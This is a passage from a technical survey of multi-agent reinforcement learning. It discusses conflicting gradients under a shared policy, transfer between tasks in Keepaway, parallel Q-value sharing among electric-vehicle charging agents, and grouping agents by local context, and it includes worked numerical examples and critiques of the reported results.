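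*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the lag is avoidable. When generators outpace the trainer, finished answers pile up and age. Discarding the surplus matched the performance of synchronous training with 47% less GPU time. Discarding answers by age alone could remove too many long ones, which tend to belong to harder questions, so Li and colleagues also consider how much the policy's probabilities for the text have changed.

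### When a gradient points the wrong way

In all these systems, the learners do not interact. Nair and colleagues say they aim to solve a single-agent problem faster, and contrast this with work on agents that share an environment. The learners' copies of the environment can differ at any given moment. In one of Mnih and colleagues' experiments, every episode took place in a new random maze, but the same procedure generated the mazes for all learners. Language models that answer questions on their own also do not interact, because adding a token to a text has the same result whatever the other models are writing.

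The learners also need networks of the same shape with nearly the same parameters. Two networks that started from different random values can behave identically while using their parameters in different ways, so corrections computed for one would be useless for the other.

Even with identical parameters, agents with different neighbours can need opposite corrections. Take robots A and B at their separate doorways, where entering pays 1 if the neighbour gives way and the detour always pays 0.6. They share a policy with one parameter θ, and enter with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If the neighbour gives way with probability g, the expected reward is

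J = p · g + (1 − p) · 0.6

and its gradient is

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)(g − 0.6)

At p = 0.5, A's gradient is 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.6) = +0.075, and B's is 0.25 × (0.2 − 0.6) = −0.1. Each gradient is correct only for the robot that computed it. If both robots update the shared parameter equally often, B's larger gradient outweighs A's, and the policy moves towards the detour. A then does worse, as it did when the robots pooled their transitions.

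The remedies for staleness do not help here, because neither gradient is stale. A synchronous update would average the same two gradients. Importance weights correct for differences between policies, but both robots follow the same policy, so every weight is 1. A smaller learning rate would only slow the drift towards the detour. As with pooled transitions, the conflict would disappear if the network's input included which type of neighbour is at the door.

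## Transfer from a finished source task to a new target task

In transfer learning, an agent finishes learning a source task, and what it has learned becomes the starting point for the same agent or another one to learn a target task. For example, robots A and B could not share one policy at their doorways, but either could have started from the other's policy and then corrected it. The starting point does not have to be correct, because new experience gradually overwrites it, whereas pooled data stay biased for as long as the pooling continues.

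*Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that transfer requires a mapping between the source and target tasks, because their state variables and actions may differ.

### Inter-task mappings

Taylor, Stone and Liu (2007), in *Transfer Learning via Inter-Task Mappings for Temporal Difference Learning*, describe how two tasks are related with a pair of functions. The function χ_X assigns to each state variable of the target task the most similar state variable of the source task, and χ_A does the same for actions. Both run from target to source, because every Q-value in the target task needs something to start from. For a Q-table the rule is

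Q_target(s, a) ← Q_source(χ_X(s), χ_A(a))

where χ_X(s) is the source state that corresponds to s. The target agent then learns as usual.

For example, a hunter like Tan's, with a visual depth of 2 (26 states) and four moves, might have learned to catch one prey alone. In the target task, two hunters must reach the prey's cell together. Each can also see its partner and has a fifth action, waiting.

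| Target task | Counterpart in the source task |
|---|---|
| Position of the prey | Position of the prey |
| Position of the partner | None |
| Up, down, left, right | Up, down, left, right |
| Wait | None |

The target table has 26 × 26 × 5 = 3,380 entries. The simplest way to fill it is to ignore the partner's position, copying each source value into 26 entries, one for each partner position. This fills 2,704 entries. The designer has to choose values for the other 676, which are for the waiting action.

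Suppose the prey stands still two cells to the right, a capture earns 1, and γ = 0.9. The source values are then 0.9 for moving right and 0.73 for each of the other moves. If waiting starts at 0, the hunter will hardly ever try it. If it starts at the average of the four moves, 0.77, it ranks above three of them. The copied 0.9 may be too high, since it is correct only if the partner can reach the prey at the same moment. Learning soon corrects a value that is too high, because the hunter keeps choosing the action and getting a lower return than estimated, but a value that is too low can persist because the hunter rarely tries the action.

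Mapping the joint actions of a whole team is harder. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Transfer Learning with Level-Adaptive Credit Assignment* (2021) points out that the size of such a mapping changes with the number of agents. If each hunter has four moves, two hunters have 16 joint actions and three have 64.

### A test in simulated soccer

Taylor, Stone and Liu tested their method on Keepaway, a simulated game in which a team of keepers tries to keep a ball inside a 25-metre square while a team of takers tries to take it. The keeper with the ball either holds it or passes to a particular teammate. The keepers learn to make this choice using Sarsa, with a reward equal to the number of time steps the ball stays in play. The takers follow fixed rules.

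The source task had three keepers and two takers, with 13 state variables and three actions. The target task had four keepers and three takers, with 19 state variables and four actions. Passing to the third-closest teammate had no counterpart in the source task, so Taylor and colleagues mapped it to passing to the second-closest. They mapped the distances and angles of the extra players in the same way.

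The main experiments used tile coding, so transfer meant copying tile weights. Any weight still at zero afterwards was set to the average of the others. The table shows how many simulated hours of play the four keepers needed to learn to hold the ball for an average of 11.5 seconds.

| Source episodes | Hours in source task | Hours in target task | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.84 | 30.84 |
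| 10 | 0.03 | 24.99 | 25.02 |
| 250 | 0.67 | 16.98 | 17.65 |
| 1,000 | 2.75 | 16.95 | 19.70 |
| 3,000 | 9.67 | 9.12 | 18.79 |
| 6,000 | 21.65 | 8.56 | 30.21 |

Ten source episodes last about two minutes, too short for the keepers to learn much, yet they shortened training by almost six hours. Much of this is probably due to setting unused weights to the average weight, which gives them a plausible size. Without that step, the target task took 25.68 hours after 100 source episodes instead of 17.71, but after 3,000 episodes the step made little difference. Arbitrary sizes did not work as well. Keepers whose weights all started at 0.5 took 35.03 hours, and none whose weights started at 1 reached the threshold within 45 hours.

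The mapping mattered too, but it did not have to be perfect. When Taylor and colleagues mapped the new pass to holding the ball, the target task took 10.33 hours after 3,000 source episodes. When they gave all the new variables and actions the average weight instead of mapping them, it took 12.00 hours. Both times are longer than 9.12 hours but far shorter than 30.84 hours.

### Measuring the gain

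*Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) lists several measures of successful transfer. The jumpstart is the improvement in initial performance on the target task. Asymptotic performance is the level the agent finally reaches. Learning speed is usually measured as the time needed to reach a chosen performance threshold. Total reward during training reflects all three.

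A transfer method can do well on one measure and badly on another. Keepers with 1,000 episodes of source training initially held the ball for 8.92 seconds in the target task, compared with 8.46 seconds for untrained keepers, a difference that could be due to chance. Even keepers with 6,000 episodes held it for only 9.24 seconds. Transfer therefore gave almost no jumpstart, although it greatly reduced the time to the threshold.

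Each measure also has a weakness. The threshold is arbitrary, and it can be hard to tell when an agent has reached its final level. The transfer ratio, which is the gain in total reward divided by the total reward without transfer, depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. If one agent collects 1,000 with transfer and another collects 500 without it, the ratio is 1. If both also receive a bonus of 500, the ratio falls to 0.5, although neither agent has behaved differently.

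Whether an evaluation counts the time spent training on the source task can matter even more. Taylor and Stone observe that most of the methods they surveyed were evaluated without counting it. This is reasonable if the source agent already exists or if many target tasks can reuse its knowledge. If an agent learns the source task only to prepare for one target task, the total training time should include the time spent on both tasks.

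In the Keepaway table, training for 6,000 source episodes gives the shortest time in the target task, but training for 250 gives the shortest total time across both tasks. With 6,000 episodes, source training takes almost as much time as it saves in the target task. For keepers that used radial basis functions, which are similar to tile coding but smoother, source training took more time than it saved. After 3,000 source episodes, their time in the target task fell from 19.52 to 14.48 hours, but their total time rose to 26.34 hours.

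The gain also depends on how well the comparison agent learns. In the main experiments, keepers took a random action 1% of the time. When Taylor and colleagues raised this to 5%, keepers without transfer needed only 17.57 hours, almost as few as keepers with 1,000 source episodes had needed at 1%. Keepers with transfer improved to 12.84 hours, or about 15.6 including 2.75 hours of source training, so the total saving shrank from 11 hours to two. Much of the original saving therefore came from comparing transfer with a poorly tuned learner.

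### Transferring a small bias

Boutsioukis, Partalas and Vlahavas (2011) developed a transfer method specifically for multi-agent tasks. Da Silva and Costa (2019), in *A Survey on Transfer Learning for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describe how it works. A person supplies the mapping between the tasks. For each target state, the method finds the action with the highest Q-value in the corresponding source state, and adds a small bias b to the Q-value of the matching target action. If all Q-values otherwise start at zero, this amounts to

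Q_target(s, a) ← b if χ_A(a) is the best source action in χ_X(s), and 0 otherwise.

In the hunting example, moving right would start at b and every other action, including waiting, at 0, so the designer does not have to invent a value for waiting. The method transfers a preference for certain actions rather than estimates of their values. This helps when the best action is the same in both tasks but its value differs, as it would for a hunter that now has to wait for its partner.

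An agent can also unlearn a small bias quickly if the mapping is wrong. Suppose the favoured action is really worth 0 and the next-best action has a Q-value of 0.05. With α = 0.1, a bias of 0.1 falls below 0.05 after seven updates, while a copied value of 0.9 takes 28. Da Silva and Costa mainly object that the method needs a very detailed mapping, which people often cannot provide for complex tasks.

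Boutsioukis and colleagues transferred from both single-agent and multi-agent tasks, and found that the method could shorten learning and improve final performance. Adam Taylor, Dusparic and colleagues (2013), in *Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Systems Through Parallel Transfer*, report that a multi-agent source had no benefit over a single-agent one, but caution that this may not hold in other tasks.

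A single-agent source task is easier to learn than a team task, although it teaches the agent nothing about working with others. What an agent learns in a team depends on its partners, and the target task may have different ones.

The Keepaway experiments support the second explanation, because in two comparisons an easier source task helped more than one more similar to the target. When the target was five keepers against four takers, training first on 500 episodes of three keepers against two takers reduced learning time from 22.58 hours to 6.76. The same number of episodes of four against three, which is closer to the target, reduced it only to 13.44. In the other comparison, the target keepers passed inaccurately. After 3,000 source episodes, they took 24.17 hours to learn if the source keepers had passed accurately, and 29.86 if the source keepers had also passed inaccurately.

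Researchers still use simpler tasks as sources. *Enhancing Two-Player Performance Through Single-Player Knowledge Transfer* (2024) transfers knowledge from single-player to two-player Atari games. *Investigating transferability in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Artaud, Pina and colleagues, 2025) compares transfer between cooperative tasks to athletes' practising in simple situations before a real game.

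### Transferring only coordination

Conversely, Vrancx, De Hauwere and Nowé (2011), in *Transfer Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination*, transferred only what an agent had learned about dealing with others. In their grid worlds, each agent walks to its own goal, and agents that try to enter the same cell collide. An agent's state starts as only its own position and expands to include another agent's position only in danger states, where a statistical test shows that the other agent's position affects the immediate reward. Like the test used by Zhou and colleagues' warehouse robots, this one misses harm that appears only several steps later.

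The source task was an empty 5 by 5 grid with no goals. The learner and one other agent moved at random for 50,000 steps, with a penalty of 10 for each collision. The learner stored the danger states as relative positions, and a rule-learning program turned them into a classifier. In Vrancx and colleagues' example, the rules mark a state as dangerous whenever the agents are at most two moves apart.

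The learner took this classifier and the Q-values of the danger states to the target task. When the classifier flagged a situation, the agent gave it a separate entry in its table, starting from the transferred Q-values. It learned the route to its goal from scratch. (Da Silva and Costa's survey mentions only the rules, but the agents transferred Q-values as well.)

The table compares these agents with agents that had to find the danger states during the target task. The figures are totals over 2,000 episodes, averaged over 25 runs. TunnelToGoal, ISR and CIT are grid worlds.

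| Target task | Steps without transfer | Steps with transfer | Steps including source training | Collisions without transfer | Collisions with transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TunnelToGoal, 2 agents | 22,108 | 40,845 | 90,845 | 484 | 117 |
| ISR, 2 agents | 32,042 | 34,059 | 84,059 | 558 | 205 |
| CIT, 2 agents | 136,650 | 39,848 | 89,848 | 517 | 297 |
| TunnelToGoal, 3 agents | 34,423 | 68,839 | 118,839 | 19,923 | 1,415 |
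| ISR, 3 agents | 2,151,608 | 65,365 | 115,365 | 1,620 | 519 |

Transfer reduced collisions in every task, but it reduced the number of steps in only two, CIT and ISR with three agents. Both reductions remain when the 50,000 steps spent on the source task are counted. The gain in ISR is more than three standard errors. The remaining gain in CIT is about 47,000 steps, but it is uncertain because the runs without transfer varied so much that this is only about one standard error.

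Vrancx and colleagues conclude that their method suits complex problems, and small ones where failing to coordinate has serious consequences. The second recommendation holds only if collisions in the source task are harmless. Two agents moving at random in a 5 by 5 grid collide on about 3% of steps, or roughly 1,500 times in 50,000 steps. That is more collisions than transfer prevented in four of the five target tasks, so for real robots the source training would have to happen in simulation.

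The transferred classifier also stayed fixed, whereas transferred Q-values change with experience. After only 10,000 or 25,000 steps of source training, the classifier missed some danger states, and the agents could not add them later. It could also be too cautious. In the larger two-agent worlds, agents with transfer ended up slightly slower than the others, mostly because they moved away from partners that would not have hit them. The classifier came from an agent whose partner moved at random, but partners that have learned their routes are more predictable, so the local dynamics had changed.

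### Negative transfer

To see when transfer fails, Taylor, Stone and Liu changed the reward in the source task. In a variant they called Giveaway, keepers lost a point for every time step the ball stayed in play, so the best policy was to give the ball to the takers as soon as possible. Giveaway's states and actions matched those of Keepaway as well as the original source task's had, but its goal was the opposite.

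Keepers that first trained for 3,000 episodes on the source task, Giveaway, took 32.94 hours to learn the target task, compared with 30.84 hours without transfer. Taylor and colleagues describe this slowdown as statistically significant, but it is only about 1.1 standard errors, given their standard deviations and about 30 runs per group, so it may be due to chance. The loss is clearer when source training is included, which brings the total to 37.10 hours. Keepers that trained for only 1,000 episodes on Giveaway learned the target task slightly faster than those without transfer.

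Reversing the sign of the Giveaway values would not make them useful for Keepaway, because knowing the best policy for a task does not reveal the worst one, or vice versa. For example, a trained Keepaway player typically holds the ball until a taker comes within about 6 metres and then passes. With its values' signs reversed, it would pass until a taker came that close, which is a poor way to lose the ball quickly.

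Taylor and colleagues suggest that transfer will help if, on average, the best source action corresponds to the best target action, the source Q-values are about the right size for the target task, or both. In another variant, keepers earned one point per action instead of one per time step. They could still learn to keep the ball, but their Q-values measured actions instead of time. After 3,000 episodes of this variant, learning the target task took 19.42 hours, about twice as long as after ordinary Keepaway but still much less than without transfer.

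Adam Taylor and colleagues note that there is no reliable way to tell in advance whether a source task contains anything useful. People find this difficult too. In experiments by Gick and Holyoak, most people who had seen a problem and its solution failed at first to solve a similar one, but 90% succeeded once the experimenters told them to use the earlier strategy.

### Finding the mapping automatically

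In early studies, people wrote the mappings by hand, but some later methods try to learn them. Adam Taylor and colleagues describe a method by Ammar and colleagues that projects the states of both tasks into a common space and matches each source state with a target state. One version also gives a hint about whether transfer is worthwhile. If the common space needs nearly as many dimensions as the two tasks combined, the tasks probably have little in common.

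A person can also describe both tasks in terms of objects, such as hunters, prey and walls, and let a program derive the mapping from the description. Da Silva and Costa cite their own earlier method of this kind. The method reduces the manual work but does not remove it.

*Multi-Agent Policy Transfer via Task Relationship Modeling* (2022) measures how similar tasks are instead of matching their variables one by one. Each source task gets a fixed vector orthogonal to the others. A neural network learns to map each vector to the parameters of a forward model, which predicts what happens next in that task. For a new task, the method looks for the weighted sum of source vectors that gives the best predictions. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, would mean the new task resembles the first source much more than the second. This procedure comes close to testing whether the tasks' dynamics agree,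 but it requires some experience of the target task, and transfer is meant to reduce how much of that is needed.

Successor features are another option when the tasks differ only in their rewards. They record the expected discounted count of each rewarded or penalised event under a policy, separately from the size of the reward or penalty. Suppose a hunter captures its prey on the third move. With γ = 0.9, it can expect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 discounted moves and 0.81 discounted captures. If the reward for a capture is 10 and the penalty for a move is 1, the hunt is worth 8.1 − 2.71 = 5.39. If the penalty is 3 instead, the hunter can calculate that the hunt is worth −0.03 without trying it.

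*Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games* (2025) extends successor features to two-player games in which the players take turns, see the whole state, and have opposite interests. It argues that the usual transfer methods, which copy values or equilibria between games, can fail when the games differ significantly. Successor features still depend on the transitions, though, so if the opponent changes its behaviour, the expected number of moves and captures changes too.

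Mapping between tasks with different representations is still a research problem. Serrano, Martinez-Carranza and Sucar (2024) review methods for doing this and attribute the growing interest in them to scarce data in fields such as robotics.

### What the methods assume

The source agent's knowledge must have stopped changing before transfer, but the agent does not need to have mastered its task. In Keepaway, training on the source task for only 250 episodes gave the lowest total time. The target agent still has to wait for the source agent to stop learning. Adam Taylor and colleagues avoid this wait by letting both agents learn at the same time.

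Agents in the target task are free to interact. Source knowledge affects only how they start, and they then learn under the dynamics they face. These dynamics still change as their partners learn, so transfer does not solve non-stationarity.

Giving every agent the same initial values can also make it harder for them to take on different roles. Taylor, Stone and Liu copied the weights of one source keeper into all four target keepers. Keepers that always started in the same place seemed to specialise, but they saw no sign of specialisation when the keepers' starting positions varied. In the task with two landmarks, identical initial values would send both agents to the same landmark, and they would first have to learn to behave differently.

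## Transfer while both agents are still learning

In 2013, Adam Taylor and colleagues introduced Parallel Transfer Learning, which lets agents transfer knowledge without waiting for a source task to be finished. The agents can exchange Q-values throughout learning, so each is both a source and a target. Agents that periodically merge their whole Q-tables also share while they learn, but each has its own copy of the task. In Parallel Transfer Learning, agents can share an environment, and they send only a few selected values to selected partners.

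The method should help most in states that rarely occur. If each of six agents visits a certain state once a month, a lone agent needs ten months to visit it ten times, while the six together make ten visits in less than two months. An agent that joins late can also start from what the others have learned. At the beginning, however, no agent has anything useful to send, so the agents start no better than they would alone.

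### One time step

At each time step, an agent decides whether it has useful information for another agent and, if so, sends it. Taylor and colleagues leave this decision to the sender because they consider it impractical for receivers to request every value they need. An agent could send a value whenever it changes, but this would use a lot of bandwidth, and many of the values would be based on only one or two visits. It could wait until the value has settled, but the receiver may have to act before then. Taylor and colleagues suggest sending little at first, more as the values become reliable, and less again when there is little left to learn.

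The sender also has to choose a recipient. With N agents there are N(N − 1) possible transfers at any moment, which is 30 for six agents and 9,900 for a hundred. A value is most useful to an agent that has never visited the state, so the best partner is often exploring a different part of the environment. An agent could find such partners by picking those whose Q-tables are least correlated with its own, but it would need everyone's full table. A less demanding way is to look at the updates that the agents already exchange to coordinate, which show what each of them is experiencing.

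Next, the agent checks its messages and decides whether to merge the values it has received. If it has no value for a state, it accepts the received one. Otherwise it has to guess which value is closer to the true one, which neither agent knows. Taylor and colleagues base the guess on how Q-values change during learning. Suppose an agent's value for some action has risen from 0 to 0.10, 0.19 and 0.27 over three visits. The true value is probably higher still, so a received value of 0.6 is plausible and one of 0.05 is not. If the last few changes had been tiny, the value would be close to settling and the agent would discard the message. Received values only have to be good enough to reduce the number of visits an agent needs, so they should count for less as its own values settle.

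Agents can pass on merged values, which spreads information to agents that have no direct contact. But the procedure does not record whose visits a value is based on, so a value can return to its original sender through a third agent and look like independent confirmation. Without private counts, Kretchmar's agents would have made a similar error by counting the same trials twice.

### Six vehicles and one transformer

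Taylor and colleagues tested the method in a simulated neighbourhood of six houses, each with an electric vehicle controlled by its own agent. The transformer that supplies the houses can charge only two vehicles at a time. Each vehicle is available for 11.5 hours and needs an average of 3.5 hours of charging for its normal use. If all six are available during the same hours, they need 21 of the 23 vehicle-hours the transformer can provide, so they have to take turns with almost no idle time. The transformer can't give all six a full charge, which takes five hours per vehicle.

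These agents interact. They used Distributed W-Learning, in which each agent considers its neighbours' objectives as well as its own. At every step, they also observed the load on the transformer before acting, which gave them some information about what the other vehicles were doing.

In the first experiment, Taylor and colleagues compared three rules for choosing what to send. They ran the experiments three times, for 30 simulated months, and counted how often the transformer's load exceeded its target.

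| Rule | State that the agent sends | Early results | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest change | The one whose value changed most between two consecutive steps | Poor | Best of the three |
| Most visited | The one it has visited most often | Best of the three | Levelled off early, at a worse level |
| Converged | A random one whose value has settled and is not zero | Almost no effect | Slow improvement |

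The rules made little difference to the drivers. With each of them, about one vehicle every three days came home with an empty battery.

The greatest-change rule did badly at first because almost all the values were still zero, so the state an agent had just visited was the one that had changed most, however little experience the agent had of it. Suppose that in some situation charging is worth 0.1 and waiting is worth 1, and one vehicle tries charging first. With α = 0.1, its value for charging rises from 0 to 0.01. This is the greatest change in its table, so it sends the new value to a vehicle that has never been in that situation. The receiver now has 0.01 for charging and 0 for waiting, so it chooses charging except when it explores. If it picks one of the two actions at random on 10% of its visits, it will take 20 visits on average to try waiting.

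Vehicles learning alone can make the same mistake, but half of them would happen to try waiting first and discover that it is better. Sharing can spread one vehicle's unlucky first choice to all the others.

Once the agents had overcome this bias, the same rule helped them, because it favours states that an agent has visited recently, including rare ones. Agents also pass on values that have changed because of a message. By contrast, agents that send their most visited states tend to repeat the same information, often about states the others also visit frequently.

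Grounds and Kudenko's agents also sent their largest changes, but measured them since the last message rather than over a single step. Taylor and colleagues discussed but did not test a similar rule, which measures the change since the last transfer to a particular partner.

### Overtaking agents with a head start

The second experiment compared parallel transfer, using the greatest-change rule, with no transfer and with sequential transfer from three source tasks. Two source tasks had a smaller or a larger transformer, and the third had the same transformer but different rewards. Each source agent had learned for 30 months.

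Parallel transfer at first performed worse than no transfer, but overtook it after 7.74 months and passed sequential transfer from the differently sized transformers 1.93 months later. By then the sequential agents had been learning for almost 40 months, including the source task, and the parallel agents for fewer than ten. This comparison overstates the time saved if a shorter source task would have been enough. In Keepaway, the lowest total training time came from a short source task, and Taylor and colleagues did not report any shorter source runs.

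The crossing times are less precise than they look. Taylor and colleagues counted overloads in twelve-day periods, and 7.74 and 1.93 months are 20 and 5 of these periods converted to 31-day months. The published curves are also moving averages, which makes it harder to tell exactly when one method passes another.

Three runs are also too few to rule out chance. If two methods were equally good, there would still be a 10% chance that all three runs of one beat all three runs of the other. The difference between two three-run averages would have to be about 2.3 times the standard deviation between runs to be significant at the usual 5% level. Taylor and colleagues report no statistical test. The greatest-change rule's poor start is fairly credible because it has a clear mechanism. The final ranking of the three rules and the exact crossing times are much less certain.

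Of the three source tasks, the one with different rewards gave the best results, and parallel transfer only roughly matched them by the end. Taylor and colleagues explain that this task's Q-values differed in size from the target task's but favoured the same actions. The difference in size does no harm in sequential transfer, because the target agent starts with a whole table on one scale. It would be risky in parallel transfer, where the agent mixes received values with its own. Suppose a vehicle values charging at 0.5 and waiting at 0.4, while its partner, whose rewards are ten times as large, values them at 5 and 4. Both prefer charging, but if the vehicle copies only the partner's value for waiting, it compares 0.5 with 4 and waits.

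*Channel Selection for Wi-Fi 7 Multi-Link Operation* (Iturria-Rivera, Chenier and colleagues, 2023) applies parallel transfer to Wi-Fi access points. Three groups of agents each chose channels in a different frequency band. In one version, each group's training target included a weighted average of the other groups' Q-values, so a group with larger rewards could dominate the other groups' choices. To prevent this, the researchers rescaled all rewards to lie between −1 and 1. Rescaling makes the Q-values comparable in size, but they can still differ because the groups' tasks differ. The researchers also caution that the tasks must be related and that a careless design can cause negative transfer.

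### When a well-sampled value is wrong

An agent that treats another agent's value as an estimate of its own assumes that the true values are similar. Garant and colleagues object to this assumption. Taylor and colleagues come close to the same objection in discussing a simple merging rule, in which the receiver keeps whichever value is based on more visits. They warn that this rule would fail if the environment responded differently to different agents.

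Comparing visit counts can make an agent replace a correct estimate with a wrong one. For the robots at separate doorways, entering is worth 0.9 to robot A and 0.2 to robot B, and the detour is worth 0.6 to both. Suppose A has entered 200 times, B has entered five times and succeeded once, and both have estimated the value of entering correctly. If they compare visit counts, B replaces its estimate of 0.2 with A's 0.9 because A has entered more often. B then enters when it should take the detour.

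B's own experience would soon correct the error from a single message. With α = 0.1, B's value would fall below 0.6 after about six more entries. But by then B has entered only 11 times, so if A sends its value again, B accepts it. A's visit count measures how accurately A knows the value of its own doorway, not whether B's doorway is similar, and the more experience A has, the longer B keeps accepting A's value.

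The rule based on the direction of movement isn't a reliable safeguard either. Suppose B's estimate starts at 0 and its one success comes on the fifth attempt. B would accept a received value of 0.9, because its estimate has just risen to 0.1 and the last step was large. If the success had come on the first attempt, B's estimate would have risen to 0.1 and then declined to 0.066, and B would have rejected the same message. With random rewards, the direction of a few early steps depends largely on chance. The rule also can't distinguish a true value of 0.2 from one of 0.9 when the agent's estimate is below both.

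### Later tests with nine vehicles

In 2014, Taylor, Dusparic and colleagues developed the method further in *Accelerating Learning in Multi-Objective Systems through Transfer Learning* and tested it on nine vehicles, averaging the results over ten runs. They rejected visit counts for another reason: the counts depend on each agent's learning rate and are hard to translate between agents of different kinds. One alternative they suggest is for the receiver to take a weighted average of its own value and the received one, giving received values less weight as it gains experience.

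At the doorway, if B merged A's value after every pass with a constant weight of 20%, its value for entering would settle around 0.70, and it would keep entering. If the weight instead fell towards zero as B gained experience, the error in its value would disappear, as long as B still tried entering now and then.

But an agent with no experience of a state still accepts in full whatever values it receives. Suppose B sends A its values for the doorway, 0.2 for entering and 0.6 for the detour, before A has been there. A then takes the detour and enters only when it explores. With α = 0.1, A would need to enter about nine times to learn that entering is better. If it explores by entering on 5% of passes, that takes about 180 passes.

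Taylor and colleagues also defined a mapping from each agent's objectives to its neighbours' objectives, which would let agents of different kinds share. Da Silva and Costa nevertheless classify the method as one for agents in the same domain, where the mapping is straightforward.

In the experiment, each vehicle had three objectives: to have enough charge when its owner needed it, to keep the load on the transformer low, and to keep that load smooth. It learned a separate Q-table for each. To choose between the objectives, it also learned W-values, which measure how important it is to follow a given objective in a given state. When a vehicle follows another objective instead, the W-value moves towards the loss that results:

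W(s) ← (1 − α) W(s) + α [ Q(s, a) − (r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′)) ]

Here a is the action the overruled objective suggested. If that action was worth 0.8 and the vehicle got only 0.3 by taking another action, the loss is 0.5. With α = 0.1, the W-value rises from 0 to 0.05, which makes the objective more likely to determine the action next time.

The table shows the ratio of peak load to average load after different learning periods. Lower is better.

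| Days of learning | No sharing | Q-values shared | W-values shared | Both shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.95 | 1.83 | 1.79 | 1.65 |
| 19 | 1.84 | 1.68 | 1.72 | 1.62 |
| 29 | 1.80 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.68 |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that vehicles sharing both kinds of value did about as well after 9 days as the others did after 29. The vehicles that shared had a lower peak ratio, but on average their batteries charged to only 94% instead of 100%, and the load changed by 1,404 watts per step instead of 1,131.

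The final advantage of sharing is doubtful, because another comparison in the same paper gives different figures for vehicles that learned for 29 days without it. Their peak ratio there is 1.69, almost the same as with sharing, instead of 1.80, and their average change in load is 3,011 watts instead of 1,131. Depending on which figures are right, sharing made the load either much smoother or slightly less smooth. The saving in learning time is better supported, because the peak ratio with sharing was 1.65 after 9 days, which is better than either figure for 29 days without sharing.

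In the 2014 study, sharing helped most after short learning periods, whereas in the 2013 study it was harmful at first. One possible reason is that the two studies evaluated learning differently. The 2013 experiment counted overloads from the first day. In 2014, Taylor and colleagues let the vehicles explore for a fixed period and then assessed what they had learned, so mistakes during exploration mattered less.

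These results do little to test the assumption of similar values. All nine vehicles had the same three objectives and each needed about seven hours of charging, so many of their values were probably similar. For instance, the charge a battery gains in an hour does not depend on the other vehicles. A stricter test would include vehicles whose surroundings respond differently to the same action.

Some values, such as W-values, may have to differ between agents. In an example from Taylor and colleagues, three vehicles with a limited supply learn to take turns, each charging at every third time step. If one of them copies another's W-values, the two try to charge at the same time and overload the transformer. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend transferring only a small subset of W-values, and only during exploration. Copying Q-values for the transformer objective carries some of the same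 risk, because the load that a vehicle meets when it charges depends on which other vehicles are charging.

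## Grouping interacting agents by local context

The electric vehicles shared Q-values on the assumption that what was right for one vehicle was roughly right for another. Garant and colleagues instead use data to estimate whether two agents face similar local dynamics, and let them share raw transitions only if they do. Their agents affect one another's environments and regroup as conditions change. Choosing partners this way is unusual, since most methods for transfer between agents, according to Da Silva and Costa, assume that a trivial mapping is enough and do not select a source.

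Each agent reports to a supervisor, an agent that also collects data from a group of others. A supervisor of the two robots at separate doorways could record how often each robot's neighbour gives way. If the rates were 90% for robot A and 20% for robot B, it would keep their data separate. If B's neighbour later began to give way 85% of the time, the supervisor would let A and B share data.

### Sparse interactions

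Agents' local dynamics are hard to compare in a large system because each agent's dynamics can depend on what every other agent does. *Accelerating Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Co-learning* (Garant, da Silva and colleagues, 2014), an earlier and longer version of the work, gives the example of 1,000 agents that can each forward a task to one of three neighbours. They have more than 3¹⁰⁰⁰ joint actions, a number with 478 digits. The method therefore relies on interaction sparsity, where each agent interacts strongly with only a few others. A supervisor can then describe an agent's situation from its neighbours' reports alone.

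Hu, Gao and An (2015), in *Learning in Multi-agent Systems with Sparse Interactions*, illustrate sparse interactions with four robots on a map. The robots move freely almost everywhere and must coordinate only at narrow doorways, where one can pass at a time. Each robot has already learned its route alone. It keeps its old Q-values in states where its local dynamics have hardly changed, and relearns the rest.

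Hu and colleagues find those states by measuring the distance between every two states. This distance is the largest difference, over all actions, in immediate reward plus the discounted difference in where the action leads. A state's score is the square root of the sum of squared changes in its distances to all other states when an agent goes from acting alone to acting among others. Suppose every action ends the episode, a doorway gives a robot a reward of 1 when it is alone but 0.2 on average among others, and 100 other cells always give 0. The distance from the doorway to each other cell falls from 1 to 0.2, so the doorway scores √(100 × 0.8²) = 8. Every other cell scores 0.8 because only its distance to the doorway changes.

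This test covers changes in transitions, which the warehouse robots' test of immediate rewards would miss. But it runs only once, before learning, on data from agents that move at random, and it compares an agent with its own past. Garant and colleagues compare different agents with each other and repeat the comparison while all the agents learn.

### Why not compare Q-values or policies?

It might seem simpler to let agents share when their Q-values or policies are alike. The 2014 version gives four reasons against this:

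- Agents may have unequal experience. A beginner's Q-values are all near zero, so they look unlike an expert's even if both face the same task, and the beginner would miss the data it needs most.
- A Markov game can have several optimal policies. Two agents in identical surroundings may settle on different ones, although each one's transitions remain valid for the other.
- Features that the agents do not observe can affect their transitions, so similar Q-values may come from different dynamics.
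- Agents may have visited different states. The robots in the north and south wings have no well-estimated Q-values in common, but they have a lot to tell each other.

Garant and colleagues passed on transitions rather than policies because two agents may resemble each other only some of the time. Suppose an agent's conditions alternate between quiet and busy periods, and another agent resembles it only in busy ones. If the first agent copied the other's whole policy during a busy period, it could lose what it had learned about quiet ones. Transitions from the busy period add to what it knows about the states they cover, and it can learn from them with any off-policy algorithm.

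### One reporting interval

The method repeats the following cycle every K time steps, where K is the reporting interval:

1. Each agent sends its supervisor its last K transitions.
2. For every agent and time step, the supervisor computes context features, a few numbers that describe the agent's surroundings. It can use the neighbours' reports as well as the agent's own.
3. It averages each agent's K feature vectors into one context summary.
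4. It divides the agents into clusters with similar summaries. The experiments used k-means, which assigns each agent to the nearest of k cluster centres, and a statistical rule to choose k.
5. Within each cluster, it draws sharing partners at random, with probabilities that depend on the distances between their summaries.
6. It relays the K transitions to the chosen partners, which learn from them. The agents then start collecting again, and the supervisor forms new groups from the next reports.

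The distance between the summaries V_h and V_j of two agents is the Mahalanobis distance:

d(h, j) = √[ (V_h − V_j)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (V_h − V_j) ]

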